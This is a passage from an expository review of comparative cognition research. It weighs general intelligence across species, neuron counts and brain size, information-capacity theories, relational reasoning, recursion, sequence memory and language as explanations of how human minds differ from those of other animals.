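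Some species may also rank higher merely because they are calmer, keener or better with their hands, as Macphail objected. This is less of a problem for reversal learning than for most tests, because an animal must first learn the original choice, which shows that it can see the options and wants the reward. Reversal learning was also the test most closely related to Deaner's overall score, so the ranking is less likely to reflect only how well each species copes with laboratories.

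### Why differences within a species may not explain the gap

Even if g and G both exist, they may have different causes. The number of legs doesn't explain why some healthy people run faster than others, but it helps to explain why a cheetah is faster than all of them. Similarly, almost everyone grows up with language, so having it can explain very little of the variation in human test scores, but it could still explain much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

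Conversely, a gene that slightly improves some people's memory may contribute to human g without helping to explain why humans can learn algebra and chimpanzees cannot.

Scores on two tests can correlate negatively within each species but positively when the species are combined. Suppose three animals of one species score 1, 2 and 3 on a memory test and 3, 2 and 1 on a maze. Three animals of another species score 7, 8 and 9 on memory and 9, 8 and 7 on the maze. Within each species, the animals that are best at one test are worst at the other. But the second species is better at both tests, so across all six animals the scores correlate at 0.86. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Self-control may be a milder case in real animals. It rises with G across primate species, but Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found that different tests of it show no clear common ability among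 individuals.

Correlations between primate species might come from a shared set of mechanisms, as *General Intelligence in Another Primate* assumes human g does, or from something incidental. To address this question, the study tested 22 cotton-top tamarins and found a g factor. This result makes the first explanation more plausible, but it does not show that the same mechanism produces the correlations within and between species.

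The size of g does not show how broadly a species can learn, since g often accounts for nearly as much of the variation in cognitive performance among mice as among humans. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that g is a feature of a population sample and does not measure the generality of any individual. A theory of g alone therefore cannot explain why humans can learn so much more than other animals.

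### The case for more than one cognition

In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Juliane Bräuer, Simone Pika and colleagues reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They think many theories wrongly assume that one pressure, such as a complicated social life, produces a whole set of mental skills. Chimpanzees have a more complicated social life than orangutans, but orangutans do better on some tests of impulse control. The researchers suspect this is because chimpanzees face more competition for food and so benefit from grabbing it quickly. Dogs cooperate well with humans but poorly with each other. New Caledonian crows make remarkable tools, yet ravens and keas (a kind of parrot) do better on most string-pulling tasks.

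Some animals also do better than humans at particular tasks. Clark's nutcrackers can remember more than 100 places where they hid food months earlier. Pigeons learn the best strategy in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a player picks one of three doors, sees a losing door opened and may then switch to the remaining one. Switching wins more often, and trained pigeons switched almost every time, while people in the same experiment did not switch as consistently. The ranking of species on any single scale therefore depends partly on who chooses the tests. Humans would not come top in a test of remembering hiding places, for example.

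The best reply is that a general ability does not require equal skill at everything. Human g leaves about 60% of the variation in scores unexplained, so even people with high g can be poor at some things. Bräuer and colleagues also illustrate their argument mainly with three distantly related species that they know well, whereas Deaner and Reader looked for patterns across many more primates. If primates only had separate abilities suited to their own ways of life, there would be no obvious reason for the same species to do better on so many different measures. Pika's own ravens did about as well as apes on most parts of a broad set of tests, which is also easier to explain if some abilities are linked.

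General learning can also produce uneven skills. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools readily see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Practice can make a learned skill so quick and automatic that it looks like an instinct. Burkart and colleagues call such a skill a secondary module, and they suggest testing for it by raising young animals with another population or species. If the young acquire their foster group's skills, those skills cannot be inborn specialities of their own.

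This reply works fairly well for primates, and researchers have found similar correlations between species of birds. But the reply does not justify putting crows, dogs and octopuses on the same scale. Bräuer and colleagues accept that abilities may cluster in other species, but deny that they must cluster as they do in humans. Both sides could therefore be right if some groups of animals have a general component but no common measure applies to all groups.

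A better test would be to teach animals a solution in one domain and see whether they can apply it in another. If g reflects the capacity to learn broadly, animals with higher g should transfer more of what they learned. Burkart and colleagues recommended this experiment in 2017 and reported that no study of rodents or primates had yet compared g with transfer between domains.

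## Explaining the human difference by brain size and information capacity

If apes, crows and mice all have some general capacity to learn, humans may have much more of it. On this view, humans hold and process more information than apes but have no mental mechanism that apes lack. The extra capacity would make new kinds of thought possible, just as one more place in memory could let an animal recognise the pattern ABAB.

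This account needs a measure on which humans rank above every other animal. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, so brain size alone doesn't qualify. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain mass with what is typical for its body size, puts humans first at 7 to 8, with whales and dolphins around 3 and the African elephant at 1.3. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) point out in *The elephant brain in numbers* that capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, which have greater cognitive abilities. They think the number of neurons is a better guide.

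### Counting neurons

Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid of loose cell nuclei. She stains the nuclei that come from neurons, counts them in small samples and multiplies to estimate the total. Her best-known conclusion is that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Among primates, the number of neurons in a brain predicts its mass, and the human brain weighs about as much as expected for a primate brain with its 86 billion neurons.

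Her group's *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the ratio of neurons in the cortex to those in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, but the total number of neurons is higher than in any other primate. The paper suggests that human ancestors may have overcome an energy shortage that still limits the brains of other apes.

The whole-brain figures for apes in the table come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, and the cortical figures come from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues.

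| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 86 billion | About 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion (estimate) | About 8 billion (estimate) |
| Gorilla | About 33 billion (estimate) | About 9 billion (estimate) |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Octopus | About 0.5 billion, including the arms | Has no cortex |

The elephant figures come from half the brain of one adult male. If intelligence depended on the total number of neurons, elephants should be far more intelligent than people. But 97.5% of this elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only a third as many neurons, because the neurons were much larger. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons in the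 cerebellum help to control the trunk.

Herculano-Houzel had correctly predicted that an elephant's cortex would contain far fewer neurons than a human's. However, she had also proposed that cognitive ability correlates with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and elephants have about three times as many of these as humans. Counting only the cortex solves the problem, but she and her colleagues made this change after seeing the result, and they accept that the cerebellum contributes to thought as well as movement.

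Whales are a harder test because at least one count found more cortical neurons in pilot whales than in humans. If that count is right, the number of cortical neurons cannot fully explain why humans are more intelligent than other animals, unless pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown.

The well-known estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers differences in age, sex and brain weight, but finds no clear explanation for the gap.

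Estimates for the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies with averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. If the lowest were right and the chimpanzee estimate stayed the same, humans would have only about 25% more cortical neurons than chimpanzees, instead of twice as many.

In each of the three studies, the person with the most cortical neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. Some of this difference is probably measurement error. But if much of it is real, two people can differ in neuron count by as large a factor as the average person and a chimpanzee do, yet almost everyone learns to talk. A defender of the theory could reply that everyone is above the level at which human thought becomes possible. That may be true, but the defender would then have to specify that level.

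### Self-control and brain size

Another way to test the importance of brain size is to give many species the same tasks. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one. If the animal reached straight for the food and hit the wall of the tube, they counted it as a failure of self-control. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. The animal failed if it went back to the old place.

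Animals with larger brains generally did better. Absolute brain size predicted the results better than brain size relative to body size, and social group size was not a strong predictor.

But only seven of the 36 species were birds, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to three more species from the crow family in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. The table compares them with some of MacLean's animals.

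| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Domestic dog | 79% | 87 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's, but both species got every trial right. Brain size doesn't explain the differences within the dog family either. Coyotes did much better than dogs, though their brains are almost the same size, and wolves did slightly worse than dogs despite having larger brains. Among birds, larger brains did go with better scores, although *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports that a small songbird can also do well.

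These results count strongly against brain size as a general predictor of success on this task. They are weaker evidence that ravens have as much self-control as chimpanzees, because we can't tell which is better when both score 100%. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, doubts that we can learn much about the evolution of self-control from MacLean's results. Kabadayi and colleagues agree that the animals only had to hold back a movement, which is easier than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

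An animal may also fail the cylinder task because it doesn't know what a transparent wall is. Four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about transparent walls. Kabadayi's birds had grown up around transparent objects. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) raises a similar doubt in its title.

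The results were different on MacLean's other task, the A-not-B task. A later analysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025), reports that monkeys and apes were the only group that beat chance. But each animal had only one trial, and New Caledonian crows do better at the task after training in following a person's hands, so some of the birds may have failed because they weren't following the experimenter's hands properly.

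### Information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi have built a fuller theory on the idea that a difference in quantity sets humans apart. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time. They propose that genetic changes increased this capacity throughout the human brain, and that people learn most of what makes them different from apes.

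They also suggest that evolution could have done this by extending an existing process. An embryo makes its cortical neurons from a pool of precursor cells, and humans continue making them for longer than other primates do. Extending this process seems easier than evolving separate new mechanisms for language, mathematics and tools.

Cantlon and Piantadosi call theories that rely on one special mechanism "silver bullets". They object that a mechanism for understanding other people's minds, for example, would not explain why humans are good at mathematics. They also think many experiments behind such theories have a basic flaw, because almost any test requires an animal to learn, remember and pay attention. If apes are worse at these things, they may fail a test of grammar or social understanding without lacking any special mechanism for it.

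Their theory makes three predictions. Other species should have some success at tasks that supposedly only humans can do. Species should differ on simple tests of learning and memory. And small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new abilities.

Plenty of evidence supports the first prediction. For example, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box in one or two steps by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned a three-step solution. Chimpanzees and rooks have learned to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap, and could then do the same with similar tubes but not with ones that looked very different.

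However, most rival theories also predict partial success. If humans evolved a special mechanism for social learning, it presumably developed from something that apes already had. A chimpanzee that copies two steps but not three might have a smaller memory, or it might be less inclined to copy.

### Learning rates and memory

The second prediction is more demanding because it concerns tasks that no special human mechanism should affect much. One such task is oddity learning, in which an animal has to find food under whichever of three wooden objects differs from the other two. Chimpanzees and monkeys reached 60% accuracy within 1,152 trials, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. The differences were even clearer at 90% accuracy.

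| Learners | Trials needed to reach 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Children aged three to five | 203 |
| Children aged six | 96 |

The younger children learned about 11 times as fast as the chimpanzees, and the six-year-olds about 23 times as fast. An instinct for language or social life seems unlikely to directly help anyone find the odd block. But the children had probably heard words such as "same" and "different" and played sorting games. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the human advantage in learning such rules.

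The six-year-olds learned twice as fast as the younger children because their brains had matured and they had learned more. They had not grown more cortical neurons, since by Cantlon and Piantadosi's own account a species' number is fixed before birth. If a few years of development can halve the number of trials needed, more of the difference between children and chimpanzees might come from the same sources. Raising chimpanzees with similar games and symbols would help show how much.

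Humans also do better on most memory tests. People have learned to recognise more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours. In comparable experiments, pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000 pictures, and baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. In another test, pigeons forgot items about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as humans. In a card game where players find pairs by turning over two cards at a time, chimpanzees and macaques struggle to track even four cards, while people can manage 12.

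The most striking apparent exception is a task in which a few numerals between 1 and 9 flash on a touchscreen and the chimpanzee has to touch the places where they appeared, in the right order. With five numerals shown for less than a second, chimpanzees did about as well as people. With six, chimpanzees were right 65% of the time and people were right 80% of the time.

The chimpanzees had practised for a year, with four sessions a week and 50 trials in each, or about 10,000 trials. The people's results came from only two test sessions. Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore reasonably say that the task doesn't show chimpanzees to have better memories than humans. But it does show that a chimpanzee can briefly remember five items in order after enough practice, which makes the next part of their theory harder to defend.

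### Why a small memory could hide a pattern

Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model to support their third prediction. The model looks for short programs that produce the sequence it has seen. Given *abbabbabb*, for example, it might find this program:

$$\text{repeat}(\text{pair}(a, \text{pair}(b, b)), 3)$$

The inner "pair" joins two *b*s, the outer one puts an *a* in front to make *abb*, and "repeat" produces *abb* three times. A learner that has found this program can continue the sequence by changing the 3 to a 4, while one that has only memorised the nine letters has no reason to expect *abb* next.

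A program is useful to the learner only if it is shorter than the sequence, because otherwise it is simpler to memorise the sequence. We can see why length matters by counting every letter, number and operation in a program as one symbol. This is cruder than Cantlon and Piantadosi's method but works the same way.

| Sequence | Items to memorise | Program | Symbols in the program | Is the program shorter? |
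|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aaa* | 3 | repeat(*a*, 3) | 3 | No |
| *aaaa* | 4 | repeat(*a*, 4) | 3 | Yes |
| *abab* | 4 | repeat(pair(*a*, *b*), 2) | 5 | No |
| *ababab* | 6 | repeat(pair(*a*, *b*), 3) | 5 | Yes |
| *abbabb* | 6 | repeat(pair(*a*, pair(*b*, *b*)), 2) | 7 | No |
| *abbabbabb* | 9 | repeat(pair(*a*, pair(*b*, *b*)), 3) | 7 | Yes |

Short sequences can hardly be compressed. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible sequence with the shortest program that would produce it, using a larger set of operations. They found that a learner with room in memory for fewer than four or five items would discover hardly any patterns and could only memorise, even if it reasoned perfectly. With room for one or two more items, it would become useful to look for rules, so a small difference in capacity would produce a large difference in what an animal could learn.

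This is a good demonstration that a small memory could be enough to prevent a mind from learning rules, but it doesn't show that this is what prevents apes from learning them. Every learner in the model has the same operations, and only memory varies. Suppose we instead give one learner an extra operation that alternates two items a given number of times. It can write *ababa* as alternate(*a*, *b*, 5), which takes four symbols, so it can detect alternation after five items instead of six. A new mechanism can therefore have the same effect as a larger memory, and we can't determine from the model which of them evolved in humans.

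The chimpanzees in the numeral task raise a different problem, because if they can hold five items in memory, they should be able to find at least the simplest patterns. Baboons can also reliably remember sequences of three or four locations. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that to find a rule, the learner must compare the items and try out programs as well as hold them for a moment. That seems plausible, but then the number of items an animal can remember is not a good measure of its capacity.

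Cantlon and Piantadosi also draw on a theorem from the mathematics of computation. To check whether a string consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, a computer has to count the *a*s, and longer strings require more memory for the count. A machine whose memory grows too slowly with the length of the string can recognise only simpler patterns, such as *ab* repeated any number of times. So more memory can make a new class of problems solvable. But the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, and both human and ape brains have limited memory, so it is a useful analogy but cannot show that the two brains are separated by such a boundary.

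Children provide more direct evidence. In a false-belief task, a child must predict what someone will do when that person is wrong about something, such as where a toy is. Children usually start to succeed at around five. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations at once explained 80% of the age-related variation in their results. This ability was measured by tasks that do not involve other minds. We would expect this result if general capacity limited social understanding. But many other abilities, including vocabulary, also improve between three and five, so the result cannot show that capacity caused the change.

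Experiments with adults avoid some of this problem because the experimenter can change how much memory is available. When adults have to remember something else while they solve analogies, they pay more attention to the objects and less to the relations between them. This is good evidence that relational reasoning uses a limited general resource. It doesn't show that an ape with a larger memory would begin to solve analogies, since the adults had already learned how.

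### Measuring capacity independently

If we infer that chimpanzees have a low information capacity because they learn slowly, we can't then use their low capacity to explain why they learn slowly. The theory needs a separate measure. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that this is difficult and discuss several possibilities, including reaction times. When people choose between $n$ equally likely options, their reaction time $T$ roughly follows Hick's law:

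$$T = a + b \log_2 n$$

A choice between two options carries one bit of information and a choice among eight carries three, so $b$ is the extra time for each bit. Someone who takes an extra fifth of a second per bit processes about five bits per second. If an experimenter measured this rate in several species and it correctly predicted which could learn a new rule, the theory would have passed a serious test.

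But the rate also depends on practice and on how easily an animal can make the response. In memory tests, people remember more by grouping items or naming them. Someone who sees 1, 9, 4 and 5 may remember one year instead of four digits. The test then measures knowledge and language along with capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi also say that capacity may vary with the type of information, such as social situations or objects. If it varies a lot, a single number will not describe a species' capacity, and the theory will start to resemble the specialised explanations it was meant to replace.

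Neurons could provide a measure that doesn't depend on behavioural tests. Cantlon and Piantadosi refer to both the number of neurons in the cortex and how densely they are packed, but these can give different results. They attribute the success of crows and their relatives to neurons packed about as densely as those of monkeys. But a raven's brain has about a twenty-fifth of the volume of a chimpanzee's. Unless its neurons are far more densely packed than a chimpanzee's, it has many fewer, so number alone would not predict equal scores.

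Neuron density alone doesn't explain the human difference either. According to Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, a milligram of the cortex's grey matter contains about 21,000 neurons in humans and up to 122,000 in mice. Some combination of neuron number and density might put mice, ravens, chimpanzees and humans in the right order, but Cantlon and Piantadosi do not give a formula for it.

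## Explaining the human difference by relations, sequences and language

Many researchers doubt that a larger capacity for information fully explains human learning. They think humans also represent the world in a way that other animals do not, so an ape with a bigger memory still could not learn algebra. In Macphail's terms, this would be a difference in kind. The main proposals are that only humans can compare relations, nest structures inside each other, remember the order of events accurately, or use language to think.

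### Relations between relations

Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, argue that no other animal can do this. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but think only humans can reinterpret these relations in terms of the roles that things play. They call this the relational reinterpretation hypothesis. For example, a person who understands "John loves Mary" knows that John is the lover and Mary is the loved one, and can swap the names while keeping the roles.

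Much of the evidence comes from relational matching, the test that two hooded crows passed, in which an animal that sees AA has to choose BB rather than CD. Penn and colleagues object that it could do this by judging how varied each display looks. One measure of variety is entropy. A display of identical icons has an entropy of zero, and a display of $n$ different icons has an entropy, in bits, of

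$$H = \log_2 n$$

Sixteen different icons therefore have an entropy of 4 bits, while two have only 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should have more trouble recognising "different" when there are fewer icons, but no more trouble recognising "same".

Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons. When the experimenters reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did too when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different. This is probably the most decisive experiment for Penn and colleagues, though two baboons are a small sample.

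Other baboons had trouble applying sameness to categories. They had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. But they needed an average of 14,576 more trials to judge with 80% accuracy whether the objects in new pairs belonged to the same category.

The best counter-evidence comes from apes that learned symbols. David Premack taught a chimpanzee called Sarah to use plastic chips as words, including chips for "same" and "different". *Learning same and different relations* (Gentner, Shao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Sarah got every trial of relational matching right. Four chimpanzees also raised with people, but without symbols, were still guessing after 180 trials with feedback. In a later experiment, four chimpanzees that knew symbols for "same" and "different" passed within 96 trials, while a fifth that did not know them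 had not passed after 128. *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) attributes the success to experience with the tokens rather than to language.

Words help children in a similar way. Three-year-olds usually fail relational matching, but they passed a simplified version after learning to call pairs "same" or "different". A symbol may help by turning a relation into something the learner can match like an object. If the pairs AA and BB both remind a chimpanzee of the "same" chip, it only has to match one chip with another, which is much easier.

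Symbols are not always necessary, since three orangutans and a gorilla passed without them. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) reports success in a monkey species too. In another study, six of 28 baboons passed, but only after 15,400 to 32,100 trials.

These results make it hard to maintain that apes cannot represent relations at all. But the "same" chip might only mean "no variety" to a chimpanzee. Relational matching also does not test whether an animal can keep different roles apart, because two identical objects play the same role. The main evidence that an ape can do this is an unreplicated 1981 report that Sarah understood that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. In further tests with geometric figures, she seemed to count how many features had changed, treating a change of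 colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. A more informative test would be to teach apes a symbol for "chases", show them a dog chasing a cat and a red dot chasing a blue one, and see whether they can pick the dot that plays the dog's role.

Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thinks Penn and colleagues may dismiss animals' abilities too quickly. Gentner and Christie (2008) agree with Penn and colleagues that relational ability is central to human intelligence, but think relational ability and symbols strengthen each other. This fits the chimpanzee results better than explaining the human difference by relational ability or symbols alone. The chips helped Sarah, so symbols matter, but they did not give her human intelligence, so something else must matter too.

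### Nested structures and mental programs

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested that recursion, or nesting, might be the only part of language unique to humans. In the strongest version of their hypothesis, everything else people use for language, including the concepts behind the words, differs only in degree from what other animals have.

In 2004, Fitch and Hauser played cotton-top tamarins syllables in a female voice (A) and a male voice (B), either alternating, as in ABAB, or in equal blocks, as in AABB. The monkeys later reacted to sequences that broke the alternating pattern but not to those that broke the block pattern. People learned both easily. However, a listener can recognise AABB without nesting, by counting the syllables in each voice. Starlings later learned a pattern of this sort. Carrion crows have also produced nested brackets, though association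 may explain much of that.

Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, doubt that even humans have a special mechanism for recursion. People easily understand "The nurse that the doctor trusted left" but struggle with "The nurse that the doctor that the patient thanked trusted left", which only repeats the same construction. A survey of seven European languages found almost no such sentences in speech. Christiansen and Chater conclude that people learn to handle limited nesting through a more general ability to learn sequences.

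Supporters of recursion usually reply that people know the rule but run out of memory. That is reasonable, since someone can know how to multiply and still fail to multiply ten-digit numbers in their head. But a fixed memory limit would not explain why the same construction is harder in some languages than in others, or why practice and education help. This evidence favours Christiansen and Chater's view that nesting is at least partly a learned skill. It does not show that an ape could learn to nest, and Christiansen and Chater think humans evolved a superior ability to learn complex sequences.

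Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues proposed a broader version of the idea in 2022. They think humans have several internal languages, for shapes, numbers, music and other subjects, and use them to write short mental programs. A program for a square might be "draw a side, turn 90 degrees, and do this four times". An irregular four-sided figure needs separate instructions for its sides and angles, so it should be harder to remember. Dehaene's group attributes the human advantage to these internal languages, while Cantlon and Piantadosi, whose model also searches for short programs, attribute it to greater capacity.

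Their most striking evidence is a 2021 study in which Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and others asked people and baboons to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures. People, even young children and adults in Namibia with little schooling, did better when the other five figures were regular. Regularity did not help the baboons. A computer model of ordinary object recognition accounted well for the baboons' results, but a model that used properties such as right angles and parallel sides fitted the people's results better.

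The best counter-evidence is that two carrion crows later did better with regular figures too, although the displaced corner was easier to see in their version. Either crows also encode shapes as mental programs, or an animal can benefit from regularity without such programs. The second seems more likely, perhaps because a misplaced corner is more obvious in a symmetrical figure. The baboons' failure would then reflect a real difference between the species but provide little evidence about internal languages.

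### Memory for the order of events

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, propose a simpler difference between humans and other animals, in how they remember recent events. They think humans accurately remember the order of arbitrary events, while other animals keep only a fading trace of each event. Songbirds and bats process complex sequences of sound, but Ghirlanda and colleagues consider these abilities specialised.

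In their model, a trace has a strength $m$ that rises towards 1 while a stimulus such as a coloured light is present and fades towards 0 when it is gone:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{up}}\,(1-m) & \text{while the stimulus is present} \\ -r_{\text{down}}\,m & \text{while it is absent} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two lights follow each other without a gap, and each lasts one second. In that time, a trace rises four-fifths of the way to 1 or fades by half. The animal must tell the sequence AB from the three other sequences. We can treat the two traces as coordinates and measure how far each sequence is from AB.

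| Sequence | Trace of A at the end | Trace of B at the end | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

Sequences that are close together should be hard to tell apart, so the animal should confuse AB with BB most often and with AA least often. Experiments have found the same ranking. Ghirlanda and colleagues collected results from 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals, and their model's predictions for 68 sets of data were off by 5.9% on average. Pigeons needed 1,000 trials per sequence to distinguish AB from the others with 85% accuracy, while people exceeded 95% within 25 trials per sequence.

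Pigeons learned to tell the light sequence BAB from AAA in about 300 trials, so they could see the lights, but they hardly improved at telling BAB from AAB in about 2,000 trials. This is strong evidence that birds find order difficult, but the experiments included no great apes.

Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, therefore gave the task to four bonobos. A touchscreen showed two colours in a row, each either blue or yellow. The bonobos had to press a button on the left if blue came first and yellow second, and a button on the right after any other sequence. After an average of 2,370 trials, they were still close to chance. Five students averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

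The bonobos' failure may have had little to do with order. Half the trials were AB, and the other three sequences made up a sixth each. A bonobo that ignored the first colour and pressed left whenever the last colour was B would have been wrong only after BB, so it would have got about 83% of new trials right. Two of the bonobos had already shown they could remember a single colour when tested immediately, scoring 85% and 88%. Since the bonobos did not learn even this shortcut, they may not have understood the task. The students could also have reached their 80% target with the shortcut, although Ghirlanda's earlier results leave little doubt that people can do the full task.

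One of the bonobos, Kanzi, is also famous for learning to communicate with people. Penn and colleagues accept that the best-known animals in such projects are somewhat sensitive to word order. Kanzi got only about 63% right with the colours, so he may remember order better when it affects something he cares about.

In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) tested whether order is easier to learn when it has a visible purpose. An experimenter dropped two items into an upright tube on a box. A paper towel (A) blocked the tube, so a reward (B) dropped afterwards stayed on top of it. If the reward went in first, it fell into the box and was lost. Participants could choose the tube or a less valuable reward elsewhere, so they should have chosen the tube only after AB. In the causal condition, the experimenter turned the tube over and the reward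 fell out. In the other condition, the reward came from a separate box, so the order was just as informative but had no obvious connection with the result.

| Participants | Number in the study | Causal condition | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 77 | 81% correct | 69% correct |
| Children aged 3 to 11 | 239 | 78% correct | 52% correct |
| Chimpanzees | 13 | Three completed 300 trials without passing, and one of them passed after 324 | None completed the test |

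The study also included 24 capuchin monkeys and 23 squirrel monkeys, but they did too poorly in training to take the test. People had only 12 test trials. Children in the condition without a causal link did not catch up with those in the causal condition until they were 11. Reindl and colleagues infer that people have to work out that order matters before they can use their memory for it, and that earlier experiments may have confused these two abilities in animals.

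The results from people support this well. The evidence from chimpanzees is much weaker, because only one passed and none completed the other condition for comparison. That chimpanzee, Masindi, learned much faster than the bonobos, but on a different task. The causal version may also require less memory for order, since someone who sees the towel go in only has to remember that the tube is blocked, not how it got blocked. Reindl and colleagues say they have not refuted the sequence-memory hypothesis, and the gap between people and chimpanzees in their data is still large.

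### Language as thought or communication

Language might be the medium in which people think, so that some thoughts are impossible without it, or it might mainly let them share thoughts they would have anyway. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is primarily for communication. They point out that brain areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about other people's beliefs.

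The strongest evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal studied a man who could neither produce nor understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief" and "want". He still looked after the family finances, and he passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding what others believe. In 2005 Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve sums with brackets. Handling order and nesting in mathematics evidently does not depend on understanding grammar.

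Penn and colleagues cite patients with the opposite problem. These patients had a form of dementia and could no longer combine visual relations, but their language was still largely normal. So relational reasoning and language must depend on partly different systems, at least in adults.

The best counter-evidence is that all the people with aphasia grew up with language. Language might help people develop abilities that later work without it. Deaf children who learn sign language late have lasting difficulty with tests of other people's beliefs, and people seem to need number words to reason about large exact quantities. There is good evidence that adults can think without sentences, but it does not show that they would have learned to think as well without them.

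Deaf children also show that language needs a mind that is ready for it. Some who have no sign language to learn from invent gestures with their own structure. Apes have not done this, even with a lot of help. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reports that chimpanzees raised with people failed to speak, partly because of their anatomy, and that researchers then turned to sign language, tokens and lexigrams (symbols that stand for words). Some apes learned these well. In *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, Kanzi was right at least 83% of the time with the lexigrams for chasing, grooming and tickling. But Penn and colleagues find no clear case of an animal mastering grammar, or reasoning better about hidden causes because it had learned symbols.

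In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine their calls, and that the meanings of four combinations depended on the meanings of their parts. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" does in "bad dancer", which describes someone who dances badly rather than a bad person who dances. This weakens the claim that only humans combine meanings in this way, but it does not show that bonobos can put one combination inside another or use combinations to express an unlimited range of thoughts.

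### One ability for mathematics, tools and social life

Cantlon and Piantadosi's objection to "silver bullets" also applies here. A special ability can explain the breadth of human learning only if it helps with very different problems. It is hard to see how a grammar mechanism would help with tool use, and the people with aphasia show that adults can do some mathematics without it.

Defenders of these theories answer that one process can be useful almost everywhere. Penn and colleagues suggest that a single "supermodule" for higher-order relations serves language, social understanding and causal reasoning, because it seems unlikely that evolution produced the same improvement separately in each. Ghirlanda and colleagues give examples of how order matters in different domains. In mathematics, 3 − 5 is not 5 − 3. A door opens if you turn the handle and then push, but not in the reverse order.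 In social life, it can matter who heard the news first.

These answers show that relations and order are widely useful, but not that a change in either produced the human difference. Attention is just as widely useful, and apes have it. The proposals are also hard to separate, since "before" is a relation, and a listener must track word order to understand a nested sentence. An ape that remembered order poorly might fail tests of all three.

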